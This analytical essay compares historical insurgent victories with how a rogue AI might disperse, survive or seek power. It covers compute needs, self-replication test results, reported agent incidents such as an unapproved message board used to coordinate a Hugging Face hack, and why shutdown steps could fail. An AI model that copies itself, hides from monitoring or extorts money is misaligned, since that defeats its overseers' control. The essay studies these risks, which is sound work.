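The Taliban massed their fighters several times before the tactic worked. After American aircraft and Afghan militias drove them from power in late 2001, they rebuilt in Pakistan and the Afghan countryside. In the summer of 2006 they dug in among the vineyards and irrigation ditches of Panjwayi, near Kandahar, where a Canadian-led force killed more than 500 of them by NATO's count. The Taliban then returned to ambushes and roadside bombs. In September 2015 they seized the northern city of Kunduz, but Afghan troops with American air support retook it within about two weeks.

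In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to leave Afghanistan, and in April 2021 President Joe Biden set a date for the withdrawal. The contractors who kept the Afghan air force flying left along with the troops. By late July the Taliban controlled about half of the country's districts. They had taken many of them by persuading local garrisons to go home. They captured their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul nine days later, after President Ashraf Ghani fled.

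The Taliban had become stronger since Kunduz. They held more of the countryside, had better-trained assault units and ran shadow governments in most provinces. But they still had no aircraft and few heavy weapons, and on paper the government had about 300,000 soldiers and police. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the decision to withdraw was the single most important cause of the Afghan forces' collapse. That seems right, because the government's foreign support changed much faster in 2021 than anything about the Taliban did.

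### From Idlib to Damascus

HTS grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Syria and later broke with al-Qaeda. By 2020 it was the strongest group in Idlib, one of the last areas still outside President Bashar al-Assad's control. Al Majalla's *Six key reasons why Assad fell* reports that Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed militias had helped him expand his control from 10 percent of the country to 63 percent. A ceasefire between Russia and Turkey in March 2020 stopped his last push into Idlib, and Turkish troops in the province made another one risky.

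HTS used the next four years to organise. It ran a civilian administration. According to an analysis on the website Just Security, it also opened a military academy in December 2021, which trained professional officers and helped it absorb smaller factions. HTS built drones too, and Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, thinks they significantly helped the offensive. In *The Patient Efforts Behind Hayat Tahrir al-Sham’s Success in Aleppo*, Zelin (2024) reports that the group's leader told his lieutenants they might soon celebrate the end of Ramadan in Aleppo and Damascus.

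The attack began on 27 November 2024. The rebels took Aleppo, Syria's second city, within a day of reaching it and met little or no resistance, according to CSIS's *Syrian Rebels’ Surprise Offensive Highlights Assad Regime’s Weakness*. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Syrian civil war*, a longtime fighter said, "It's not like before." Assad's troops fought for several days outside Hama, but Damascus fell on 8 December, the twelfth day of the offensive.

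Earlier rebels had fought for Aleppo for four years and never held all of it. New Lines' *The Backstory Behind the Fall of Aleppo* notes that they had more men and resources than the force that took the city in 2024. The new force was better trained, but Assad's allies were also less able to help him. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had killed most of the leaders of Hezbollah, whose fighters had once helped to save him. Reuters' *Assad ruled Syria with iron fist before defeat in civil war* (2026) says the rebels struck while his allies were distracted. McDonald (2024), in *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, names both causes: the rebels had become more professional, and the regime and its allies were weak. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but the rebels' advance would have been much harder if Russia had sent as many aircraft as it did in 2015.

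### Does the order matter?

The political scientist Noriyuki Katagiri thinks insurgents win by changing their way of fighting in the right order. *Adapting to Win* (Katagiri, 2015) covers 148 wars between insurgents and foreign states since 1816 and sorts them by whether the insurgents fought as guerrillas, fought as a conventional army, or built a state, and in what order.

| What the insurgents did | Share that won |
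|---|---|
| Fought conventionally throughout | 19% |
| Fought as guerrillas throughout | 16% |
| Went from conventional to guerrilla war, without building a state | 0% |
| Went from guerrilla to conventional war, without building a state | 0% |
| Built a state before a final conventional phase (two versions) | 80% and 100% |

Katagiri assigned the sequences after the wars were over, so the last row supports Mao's stages less strongly than it appears to. Suppose that 100 movements set out to build a state and then an army, that the government destroys 90 of them along the way, and that eight of the remaining ten win. Counting only the movements that completed the sequence gives a success rate of 80 percent, but a movement just starting out has an 8 percent chance. The two state-building categories also contain very few wars, as Captain Nicholas Reinhold points out in his review for an American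 air force journal. He adds that nearly all of these wars are recent and that Katagiri left out the American war in Vietnam. Martin (2015), in *Book review*, thinks the book has excellent ideas but ignores how complex irregular war is.

Katagiri classes the Viet Minh's war against France as a success. Yet in 1951 Giap moved to conventional battle before he was ready, roughly as the movements with a zero success rate had done. If China had not rebuilt his divisions, Katagiri might have classed the war differently. Whether a movement makes this change "too soon" depends partly on whether it can survive misjudging its readiness.

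The figure for guerrillas who never changed their way of fighting also obscures a large improvement. They won one of 24 wars before 1945 and four of eight since. Eight wars are too few to give an exact rate, but so large an improvement is unlikely to be chance. One likely reason is that foreign powers can withdraw, and since 1945 they have more often decided that a distant war was not worth continuing. A government fighting in its own country usually cannot withdraw, so Katagiri's rates may not apply to ordinary civil wars.

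### Rebels at the gates of the capital

Rebels who want to rule a country usually have to take its capital, and many who reach it still lose. In *Capitals Under Siege*, Uzonyi (2025) studied civil wars from 1989 to 2019, treating each year of fighting between one rebel group and one government as a separate case. He distinguishes sieges, in which a group formed outside the capital digs in close to it, from blitzes, in which a group rushes the capital from a distance. Other groups form inside the capital and either fight from there or move out and attack it later. In February 2008 an alliance of Chadian rebels tried a blitz. They drove nearly 800 kilometres across the country, surprised the army and fought their way to the presidential palace. They had no plan for what to do if the palace held out, and tanks and helicopters forced them to retreat the next day.

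Rebels won in seven of the 44 years in which they besieged the capital (16 percent) and in 16 of the 1,803 other years (0.9 percent). Stronger rebels are more likely to attempt a siege, so Uzonyi compared groups with similar strength relative to the government. He also controlled for the country's income, area and population, and for whether the rebels wanted to replace the government. Victory was still more likely in siege years. He then compared each group's siege years with its other years, which removes lasting differences between groups, and found that the chance of victory was about 16 percentage points higher in siege years. Blitzes made no clear difference.

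Uzonyi also tried to account for why some groups besiege a capital and others do not. He estimated how likely each group was to begin a siege in a given year, then included that estimate when he predicted who won. The link between sieges and victory remained. But this method needs a factor that makes a siege more likely but affects victory in no other way, and Uzonyi used the aim of replacing the government. That assumption is doubtful, because rebels with that aim can also win without a siege, by a rush or because the president flees.

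The main weakness is the small number of victories. If three of the seven successful sieges had failed, the rate would drop from 16 percent to 9. That would still be about ten times the rate in other years, so the link is probably real. Whether sieges cause victory is much less certain. A group that can keep an army fed and armed outside the capital has usually already beaten most of the troops in its way, and Uzonyi's five-step scale cannot fully measure that strength. Comparing a group with itself in other years does not solve this problem either, because groups often besiege the capital in the year the government has become weak.

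*Hit where it hurts* (Reeder and Uzonyi, 2025) found that, in data for 2000 to 2020, the strongest rebels tended to head fairly directly for the capital. Middling groups zigzagged between other towns to gather recruits and secure their rear, and the weakest circled among small targets. The rebels who reach a capital are therefore not typical of rebels in general.

Sixteen of the 23 victories in Uzonyi's data came in years without a siege. Kabul in 2021 and Damascus, which both fell after his data end, also fell without a long siege. RUSI's *The Fall of Bashar al-Assad and Syria's Unfinished Business* describes the Syrian offensive as a blitzkrieg that kept the army off balance. Digging in may work better against a government that is still fighting, but a rush can be enough once the government has stopped. Even the Taliban's first capture of Kabul, which Uzonyi uses to illustrate a siege,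 involved both a siege and a rush. Government forces pushed the Taliban back from the city twice in 1995. In September 1996, with more help from Pakistan, the Taliban surrounded it from two sides, the government's leaders fled, and the city fell by the next day.

### Building an army or outlasting a government

There are two ways to explain these victories. One is that the rebels built an army and a state that could defeat the government. The other is that the government collapsed or lost its sponsor, and the rebels who had survived took power.

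China is the best case for the first explanation. The Communists fought enormous battles against an army that began the civil war larger than theirs, and won. The Viet Minh's victory in 1954 also depended on an army they had spent years building. But the Tamil Tigers and the Islamic State also built armies and states, and they lost everything. The Islamic State was following Mao's method, according to World Politics Review's *How Insurgents Could Beat the United States*. An army and a state seem to help only if the opponent is not much stronger.

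Cuba and Afghanistan fit the second explanation better. Batista's army and the Afghan army both greatly outnumbered their opponents, but collapsed after Washington withdrew its support. Syria lies somewhere in between. In Herrick (2026), *Why some rebel victories build states — and others break them*, the political scientist Kai Thaler expects growing rivalry between powers to make rebel victories more likely, because states such as Turkey will sponsor rebels. That rivalry can also draw a government's protectors into other wars, as it did with Assad's.

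The two explanations overlap, because rebels can help cause the government collapse that lets them take power. The United States left Afghanistan largely because twenty years of fighting had not defeated the Taliban. Afghan soldiers gave up partly because the Taliban had been killing their colleagues for years and now offered to let them go home. The RAND figures on insurgencies whose sponsors withdrew show that losing a backer can defeat rebels too, and either side may lose its backer first.

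If the second explanation is right even part of the time, win rates understate the value of survival. Suppose that each year the government has a 3 percent chance of collapsing and a dispersed movement has a 5 percent chance of being wiped out. After ten years, the government will have collapsed in about 21 percent of such wars, the movement will have been wiped out in 35 percent, and both will survive in the other 43 percent. A researcher tallying victories after ten years would leave out those surviving movements, although they still have a 3 in 8 chance of outlasting the government, the same as at the start. If the movement instead defends a stronghold and has a 20 percent chance of being wiped out each year, its chance of outlasting the government is only 3 in 23, or 13 percent.

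However, a movement can outlast a government without replacing it. The Marxist and Islamist guerrillas who had fought the Shah of Iran underground for most of the 1970s were still around when he lost power in February 1979, and they joined in the last street battles. But his police had reduced them to small groups. Ayatollah Khomeini's followers, who had the mosques and millions of supporters, took over and later crushed most of the guerrillas.

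Suppose an entirely secret movement has a 10 percent chance of taking power if the government collapses. Since it has a 3 in 8 chance of surviving until then, its chance of ever ruling is about 4 percent. A movement with a remote base area might face a 10 percent yearly risk of destruction, twice as high, but have a 70 percent chance of taking power after a collapse. Its chance of ever ruling is about 16 percent. All these numbers are invented, and a different set could reverse the order, but they show why most of the winners in the table at the start of this section had a base area as well as the ability to scatter. Castro and the Taliban could wait for their opponents to weaken, and they also had enough armed men and enough of a following to move quickly when that happened.

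### Since Damascus

By early December 2026, no insurgent group had taken another national capital. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in West Africa, had probably come closest. Nasrullah (2026), in *Victory for al-Qaeda's Affiliate in Mali Would be a Catastrophe*, recounts how JNIM and northern separatists attacked across Mali on 25 April. A truck bomb killed the defence minister at his home in the army's main camp, 15 kilometres from the capital, Bamako. The northern region of Kidal and most of Gao fell within days, and JNIM declared a siege of Bamako. The suspects arrested afterwards included serving soldiers, according to allAfrica's *JNIM's Blockade Tactics Threaten West Africa's Trade Corridors* (2026). In July, Nasrullah wrote that many observers thought Mali's fall was a matter of time.

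Five months later the government had not fallen. JNIM had been blocking fuel deliveries since 2025, and analysts quoted in ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026) said it had forced the army to spread out over a wider area and was acting as the authority in places where the state had little presence. It attacked a post on the outskirts of Bamako on 18 September, but the military ruler, Assimi Goïta, was still in office to give his independence-day address three days later, according to allAfrica's *Une fête d'indépendance sous pression jihadiste* (2026). Russian troops still supported him. Nasrullah doubts that JNIM could follow HTS's path, because it is a looser coalition spread over several countries and many of its fighters would not be satisfied with ruling only Mali.

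Rebels in northern Ethiopia had more of an army and a state than JNIM, and did worse. The Tigray People's Liberation Front led the alliance that governed the Tigray region from its capital, Mekelle. On 23 September 2026 it attacked neighbouring regions, and federal troops and allied militias drove it back, according to allAfrica's *Tigray Rebels Reportedly Abandon Capital As Ethiopian Government Forces Advance* (2026). allAfrica's *Ethiopia Captures Tigray Capital As Its Regional Rivals Meet in Egypt* (2026) reported that the front had lost Mekelle by 4 October. The front said it had withdrawn and would govern from elsewhere for now. It had also withdrawn from Mekelle in November 2020, going into the mountains and retaking the city seven months later.

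## What dispersal would cost a rogue AI

Scattering kept some guerrillas alive but left them with few recruits, little money, light weapons and poor control over their own members. A rogue AI could copy itself instead of recruiting, so it would avoid some of these problems. But every copy needs compute, which is expensive and mostly sits in buildings that other people own.

### Copies that need chips

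Hidden movements recruit slowly, partly because any newcomer may be an informer. A rogue AI could grow by copying its weights, which takes only as long as sending a large file. Each copy would start with all the skills of the original, and there would be no need to persuade it to join.

The file does nothing until someone or something loads it into the memory of fast chips. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The weights then fill 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022, holds 80 gigabytes.

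1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

So the model needs at least thirteen of these chips, not counting the working memory for the text it is processing. At about $25,000 each, they would cost more than $300,000. At full load they draw about nine kilowatts, as much as seven or eight average American homes.

Dispersal increases the number of chips a rogue AI needs. In one data centre, one copy of the model running on thirteen chips can work on dozens of tasks at once. To survive at a hundred separate sites, the AI needs thirteen chips at each, or 1,300 in all, even if each site has only one task.

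Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the number of chips needed to seven, usually with some loss of accuracy. Four of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also be enough, since each has 288 gigabytes of memory. A smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip but is less capable than the largest models of its time. An AI that spread to small machines would be limited to models that fit on them, much as the IRA got more use from plastic explosive than from its heavy machine guns.

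### Why scattered chips work slowly

A large model could also be split up, with a few of its layers at each site, but it would run slowly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers in order. Suppose the thirteen chips are at thirteen sites, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one to the next. Every token then spends 0.65 seconds in transit, and the model writes about one and a half tokens a second. Chips in the same rack exchange data in millionths of a second, and commercial services often write 50 tokens a second or more. An hour's work at that speed would take the scattered model more than a day. Petals, a research project begun in 2022, ran a model of 176 billion parameters on machines connected over the internet and got about one token a second.

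A scattered network can work on many tasks at once, so dispersal reduces its total output less than its speed on any one task. The loss of speed would be a serious handicap against defenders who react within hours, but a minor one in a project that can take months.

Training is harder to disperse because the chips have to keep coordinating their changes to the weights. In the simplest method, each chip computes corrections from its own share of the data, and all the chips average their corrections after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at four bytes per correction, this means exchanging about 40 gigabytes per step. The exchange takes a fraction of a second between chips in one server but nearly an hour over a 100-megabit internet connection, and a training run has tens of thousands of steps.

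Engineers have avoided much of this by letting each site train alone for a while before comparing results. In late 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 112 chips across three continents. The sites compared results only every hundred steps and compressed what they sent, which cut the traffic by a factor of 400. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing, compared with 96 percent when they were all in the United States.

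So distance added fairly little time to INTELLECT-1's training. The larger obstacle is gathering enough chips. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 6 × 10²² calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 8,000 times as many. Covenant-72B, a model larger than INTELLECT-1 that volunteers trained over the internet and released in 2026, narrowed the gap to about 1,000 times. The people who lent chips to INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B also wanted the projects to succeed, whereas a rogue AI might have to train on machines whose owners would switch them off if they knew.

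An AI that cannot train on a large scale falls behind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. If that lag holds, a model that escaped from a leading developer and could not improve would lose its advantage within a year, because by then anyone could download a model as good.

### The data centre as a stronghold

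Putting the chips in one building solves most of these problems, which makes a large data centre the closest thing to a stronghold that a rogue AI could have. It is productive but easy to find. Epoch AI tracks the largest ones using satellite images and building permits. A data centre is also easier to besiege than Dien Bien Phu, because it needs a continuous supply of electricity. Backup batteries last minutes, and many sites keep only a day or two of diesel for their generators. An AI with no people or machines to guard the doors could not stop the operator from cutting the power.

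An AI could instead use a data centre without the owner's knowledge, which would make it more like a secret cell inside the government's own barracks. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

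That judgement is nine months old, and METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The companies could also influence what the public read, by redacting non-public information or leaving the exercise without any announcement, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor important to its conclusions.

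A hidden deployment of this kind has fast chips in one place, so distance doesn't slow it down. But its safety depends on a single company's monitoring being poor enough to miss it.

### What copies have in common

Identical copies of a model might need much less of the checking that exposes armed groups to the police, because they have the same weights and will tend to make the same choices in the same situation.

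Dispersed copies of a rogue AI would not necessarily cooperate. They can all share an aim such as fixing a piece of software. But if the model aims to keep itself running, each copy may try to preserve only itself, and two copies could compete for the same chips. We don't know which kind of aim a rogue AI would be more likely to have.

Copies with the same weights also have the same flaws, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to break its rules across many kinds of request, in every system it has tested. A captured guerrilla can give away only what he knows, but defenders who seize one copy have the complete weights. They can test attacks on it for as long as they like and then use the best one against the rest. A thousand copies of one model are therefore less safe than their number suggests,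 just as ten cells are less safe if they all depend on one courier.

The copies could become more varied if each kept training separately, but their aims might then drift apart. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code. If a little training on one narrow subject can change a model that much, copies that learn from different work could end up with aims that none of them started with. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists gradual drift in a model's behaviour among seven warning signs that people may be losing control of it.

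Copies could limit drift by comparing notes often, but defenders might find the channel they used. OpenAI agents set up something similar in 2026, when they used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. A rogue AI spread over many sites would risk having its messages intercepted, as happened to Yacef Saadi's network in Algiers when the French were reading its letters.

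### Electricity, spare parts and money

A program needs no ammunition, but it uses electricity whenever it runs, and the machine it runs on wears out. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that software escapes the limits on physical weapons, because a robot tank that nobody controls soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while a program can go on copying itself and attacking without either. That is right about ammunition but not about fuel. If the program runs on other people's computers, they pay for the electricity and the hardware. Guerrillas have often lived off villagers in a similar way, which works until the villagers object or the army moves in.

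Chips fail often enough for wear to be a significant problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty chips or chip memory caused about 220 of them. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year, and a set of thirteen would have about a 70 percent chance of losing at least one in that time. Most of the faults were probably less serious than that, and Meta was working its chips hard. Still, parts eventually need replacing, and for now a person has to do it.

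An AI that rented chips would leave maintenance to their owner but would need an income to pay the rent. At $2 an hour for each chip, a common price in 2025, thirteen chips cost about $228,000 a year, and a hundred such sites cost nearly $23 million. That is more than the highest estimate of the IRA's yearly income. An AI that could sell skilled work might be able to earn that much. But it would depend on customers, banks and cloud companies run by people, or by other AI systems that people control, and any of them could report it or stop doing business with it.

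### What models have done in tests

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, describes how a rogue AI might get past these obstacles. In its scenario, AI agents run outside anyone's control, earn money, spend it on more compute and spread over many hidden sites so that the authorities struggle to shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large once models were capable enough. At the time, the argument was almost entirely about future models.

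Researchers in China told models to make a working copy of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that this fell short of METR's standard, which also requires a model to earn money and use it to buy more computing power. In a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), 11 of 32 systems copied themselves.

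AISI tested more of the sequence, using a set of 11 tasks. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and compute, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access, the steps that matter most for surviving in hiding. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in real conditions, but models have improved a great deal since.

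*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, tested whether models could break into another computer and start a working copy of themselves there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Anthropic's best result a year earlier was 6 percent, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The copies could go on to attack further machines. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reported that this was said to be the first known demonstration of its kind. That description is fair if it includes the break-in, since the Chinese systems had already copied themselves.

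The 81 percent figure comes from a test in which Palisade had deliberately given the target machines security holes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, but they succeeded less often. One with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts, while a newer one with 27 billion reached 33 percent on a single chip. The models that were best at breaking in were therefore unable to copy themselves. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention, and that the largest models need too much hardware to spread this way.

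Small models avoid that objection, and they are improving quickly. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on cheap household devices connected to the internet. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. These tests left out some security steps, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. In October Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would do as well by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

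A dispersed AI would have no central point that anyone could switch off, but it would grow slowly, taking days to double its number of copies. If it doubled every four days and nobody interfered, one copy would become about 1,000 in forty days. If owners and security companies removed a third of the copies in each four-day period, there would be only about 18 after forty days. If they removed more than half, the copies would die out. Because the copies share weaknesses, a single fix might remove many at once. Even a thousand small models would also lack some abilities of one large model.

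### What has happened outside tests

Nobody has publicly documented an AI that copied itself out of its owner's reach and kept running there. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes kinds of rogue activity that headlines often conflate. AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of the limits set for them, and Sourbut's main example is the Hugging Face attack. Full escape and what he calls insider infiltration were still hypothetical in October 2026. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told Futurism in May (*Be Fruitful and Multiply*) that he knew of no malware in the wild that spread by copying a language model.

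| Ability | In tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into other computers | Often succeeds against deliberately weak machines | OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026 |
| Starting a working copy on another machine | Several models have done it when told to | No known case without permission |
| Getting money or compute | Good results on simplified tasks | An experimental agent in China mined cryptocurrency without permission |
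| Staying on machines despite efforts to remove it | The weakest stage in 2025 | No known case |

The cryptocurrency case comes from Live Science's description of a December 2025 study by researchers linked to Alibaba. The agent had escaped its testing environment, but there is no sign that it used the proceeds to run copies of itself.

The gap between the two columns partly reflects what the tests measured. Palisade told its models to copy themselves, so its results measure how well they can do it, not whether they would try. The gap also partly reflects which attempts would be seen. A failed attempt inside a company might never become public, and a successful hidden one would be missing from the record, just as rebels whom police arrest before their first attack are missing from lists of civil wars.

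Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a scale of warning levels for loss of control as a whole, but it can also be applied to each ability separately. At Level 1 a worrying behaviour appears only in research, at Level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, and at Level 3 there are several incidents with a consistent pattern. Breaking in has clearly passed Level 1, while self-copying is still at that level, which it had barely reached in 2024.

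METR's focus has shifted from AI systems spread across the outside world, in its 2024 threat model, to agents inside the companies that built them, in its 2026 report. Agents inside these companies already have fast chips, electricity and staff who replace broken parts, and they would have to give up much of this to scatter.

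## What the record implies for a rogue AI's aims

Whether dispersal would be worth its drawbacks depends on a rogue AI's aims. It could try to survive, win concessions, do damage or rule, and dispersal suits some of these aims much better than others.

### Going on existing

An AI that aims only to survive would benefit from dispersal even more than guerrillas did. Guerrillas have to eat while they hide, but a copy of a model's weights can sit on a disk for years without using any chips. West Germany's Red Army Faction needed a few dozen members and help from East Germany to last 28 years. A stored copy needs less, though it can't do anything while it is stored.

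Defenders would also find it hard to know whether any copies of the AI remained. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a case where only a small group has a dangerous model's weights. The authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

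Survival is not automatic, however. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes secret groups of AI agents that formed, disappeared and formed again several times over the summer of 2026. The agents looked for resources and internet access and investigated their own mortality. OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days around the Hugging Face attack, according to a piece from Rep. Lieu's office in the US Congress. Nobody knows how much longer such agents would last if survival were their main aim.

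### Winning concessions

A rogue AI might be able to threaten great harm, but a government would have little reason to believe that a deal would stop the attacks. International inspectors watched the IRA give up its weapons, but an AI cannot prove that it has deleted its last copy. A copy that was out of contact might also never hear of the deal. An AI that has stayed hidden would have to reveal itself to bargain.

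Private companies would be easier targets. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Suppose an attack would cost a hospital $10 million and the agent demands $500,000. Paying makes financial sense if it has more than a 5 percent chance of preventing the attack. Criminal gangs already live on this kind of extortion, and guerrillas have long collected levies in much the same way. An AI could spend the money on compute, so small concessions might help it pursue larger aims.

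A government might also agree to a small concession, such as letting the AI keep running on a server that officials monitor. That would be closer to the amnesty that ended the M-19's war in Colombia than to a victory for the AI.

### Doing damage

Most hidden armed groups in Western Europe killed very few people, partly because they had few members and had to carry their bombs to the target. Software has neither limit. In 2024 a cybersecurity firm accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world by releasing a faulty update, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Dispersed insurgents have seldom won power, but we can't infer from this that a dispersed AI would do little damage.

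Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He meant that the agents would control a lasting network of hijacked computers, and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some experts told ABC News that this reads too much into the summer's events. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents did what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, called the attack a case of negligence. They may well be right about the cause, but a more capable agent could do more damage whether it escaped through negligence or cunning. An attacker could also cause enormous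 losses by controlling a small share of the internet, even if, as a better objection holds, its many separate parts would make it very hard to take over entirely.

The number of copies is a poor guide to the danger. *The Closing Window* notes that some self-copying systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. Causing damage would also make it harder for an AI to survive or to rule. A more credible threat draws a stronger response, as it did with the Marxist rebels of the Cold War, and a government that had just lost its power grid would accept much more disruptive countermeasures than one that had only been warned. An AI with either aim would therefore have a reason to avoid attention.

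### Ruling, and why hiding gets in the way

Dispersal is least useful to an AI that aims to rule. The insurgents who took power had a base area and outside help, and they eventually concentrated their forces. For an AI, the nearest thing to a base area is a large supply of compute that nobody can switch off, which would be hard to get in secret.

The recent LessWrong post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, by avturchin, argues that the need to hide would contain a rogue AI in practice. An escaped AI would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources such as money, allies, computing power and robots. Running a large training run or gathering resources would make it easier to find, but if it did neither, it would fall behind the AI systems that companies were improving openly. It could do these tasks one at a time, but that would take longer. The post compares such an AI to a start-up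 that also has to conceal its owners and its purpose.

One reader replied that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know nothing about those of several small AI companies. The writer answered that the firms that rent out data centres presumably know their customers. That seems right for the small AI companies, which hide their methods but not their existence, but a rogue AI with a convincing front company would be harder to spot.

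A simple calculation shows why a rogue AI could be much more likely to be noticed if it seeks power than if it only tries to survive. Suppose each machine it takes over has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it. If it needs ten machines to survive, it has a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed. That chance falls to 37 percent if it needs 1,000 machines, and to about one in 22,000 if it needs 10,000 to compete for power. The real risk would vary between machines. An AI that rented 10,000 chips under one contract would have to pass only one check, though probably a stricter one. An AI that was noticed once also wouldn't necessarily lose everything.

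### The reply that survival is only the first stage

A hidden AI could put off gathering resources until a war or a political crisis, when governments are distracted and their controls are weak. The Chinese Communists were close to destruction before Japan invaded China, and the Taliban could not hold a provincial capital until the Americans were leaving. An AI that lost almost nothing by waiting for years would be better placed than either group.

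Shutting down the known servers might also come too late. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes a scenario in which an AI inside a leading company obtains extra compute through requests that look legitimate and copies its weights to outside servers. By the time researchers notice the odd use of resources and try to isolate the AI, several copies are already running elsewhere.

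Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, and his co-authors make the most detailed recent case that a shutdown could fail. They list six steps that people in the United States could take against an AI that had escaped control, starting with the mildest.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | Developer or the firm using it | The AI conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
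| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to cut it off | Internet and hosting firms | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
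| Cut the power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut the power to a moderately dangerous AI running on machines that people can identify, though in a national emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Data centres also kept running on backup power in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work at all if the AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. If its copies doubled every four days and an order took twelve days, there would be eight copies by the time the order for the first one arrived.

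The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the containment argument is about gaining power and the evidence on shutdowns is mostly about survival. They conflict over whether a surviving AI could gather what it needed quickly enough once a crisis came. Castro did so with a few hundred men, but he had a large public following. The Iranian guerrillas who outlasted the Shah lost out to Khomeini's much larger movement. A rogue AI emerging in a crisis would similarly have to compete with governments, companies and their AI systems, most of which would have far more compute. But if governments reacted to the crisis by switching off every AI system, they would remove some of the rivals holding the rogue one back.

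### Whose side time is on

The RAND study found that governments did slightly better in the longest insurgencies, though the link was weak. For an AI, the effect of time depends on how fast it improves compared with everyone else's models.

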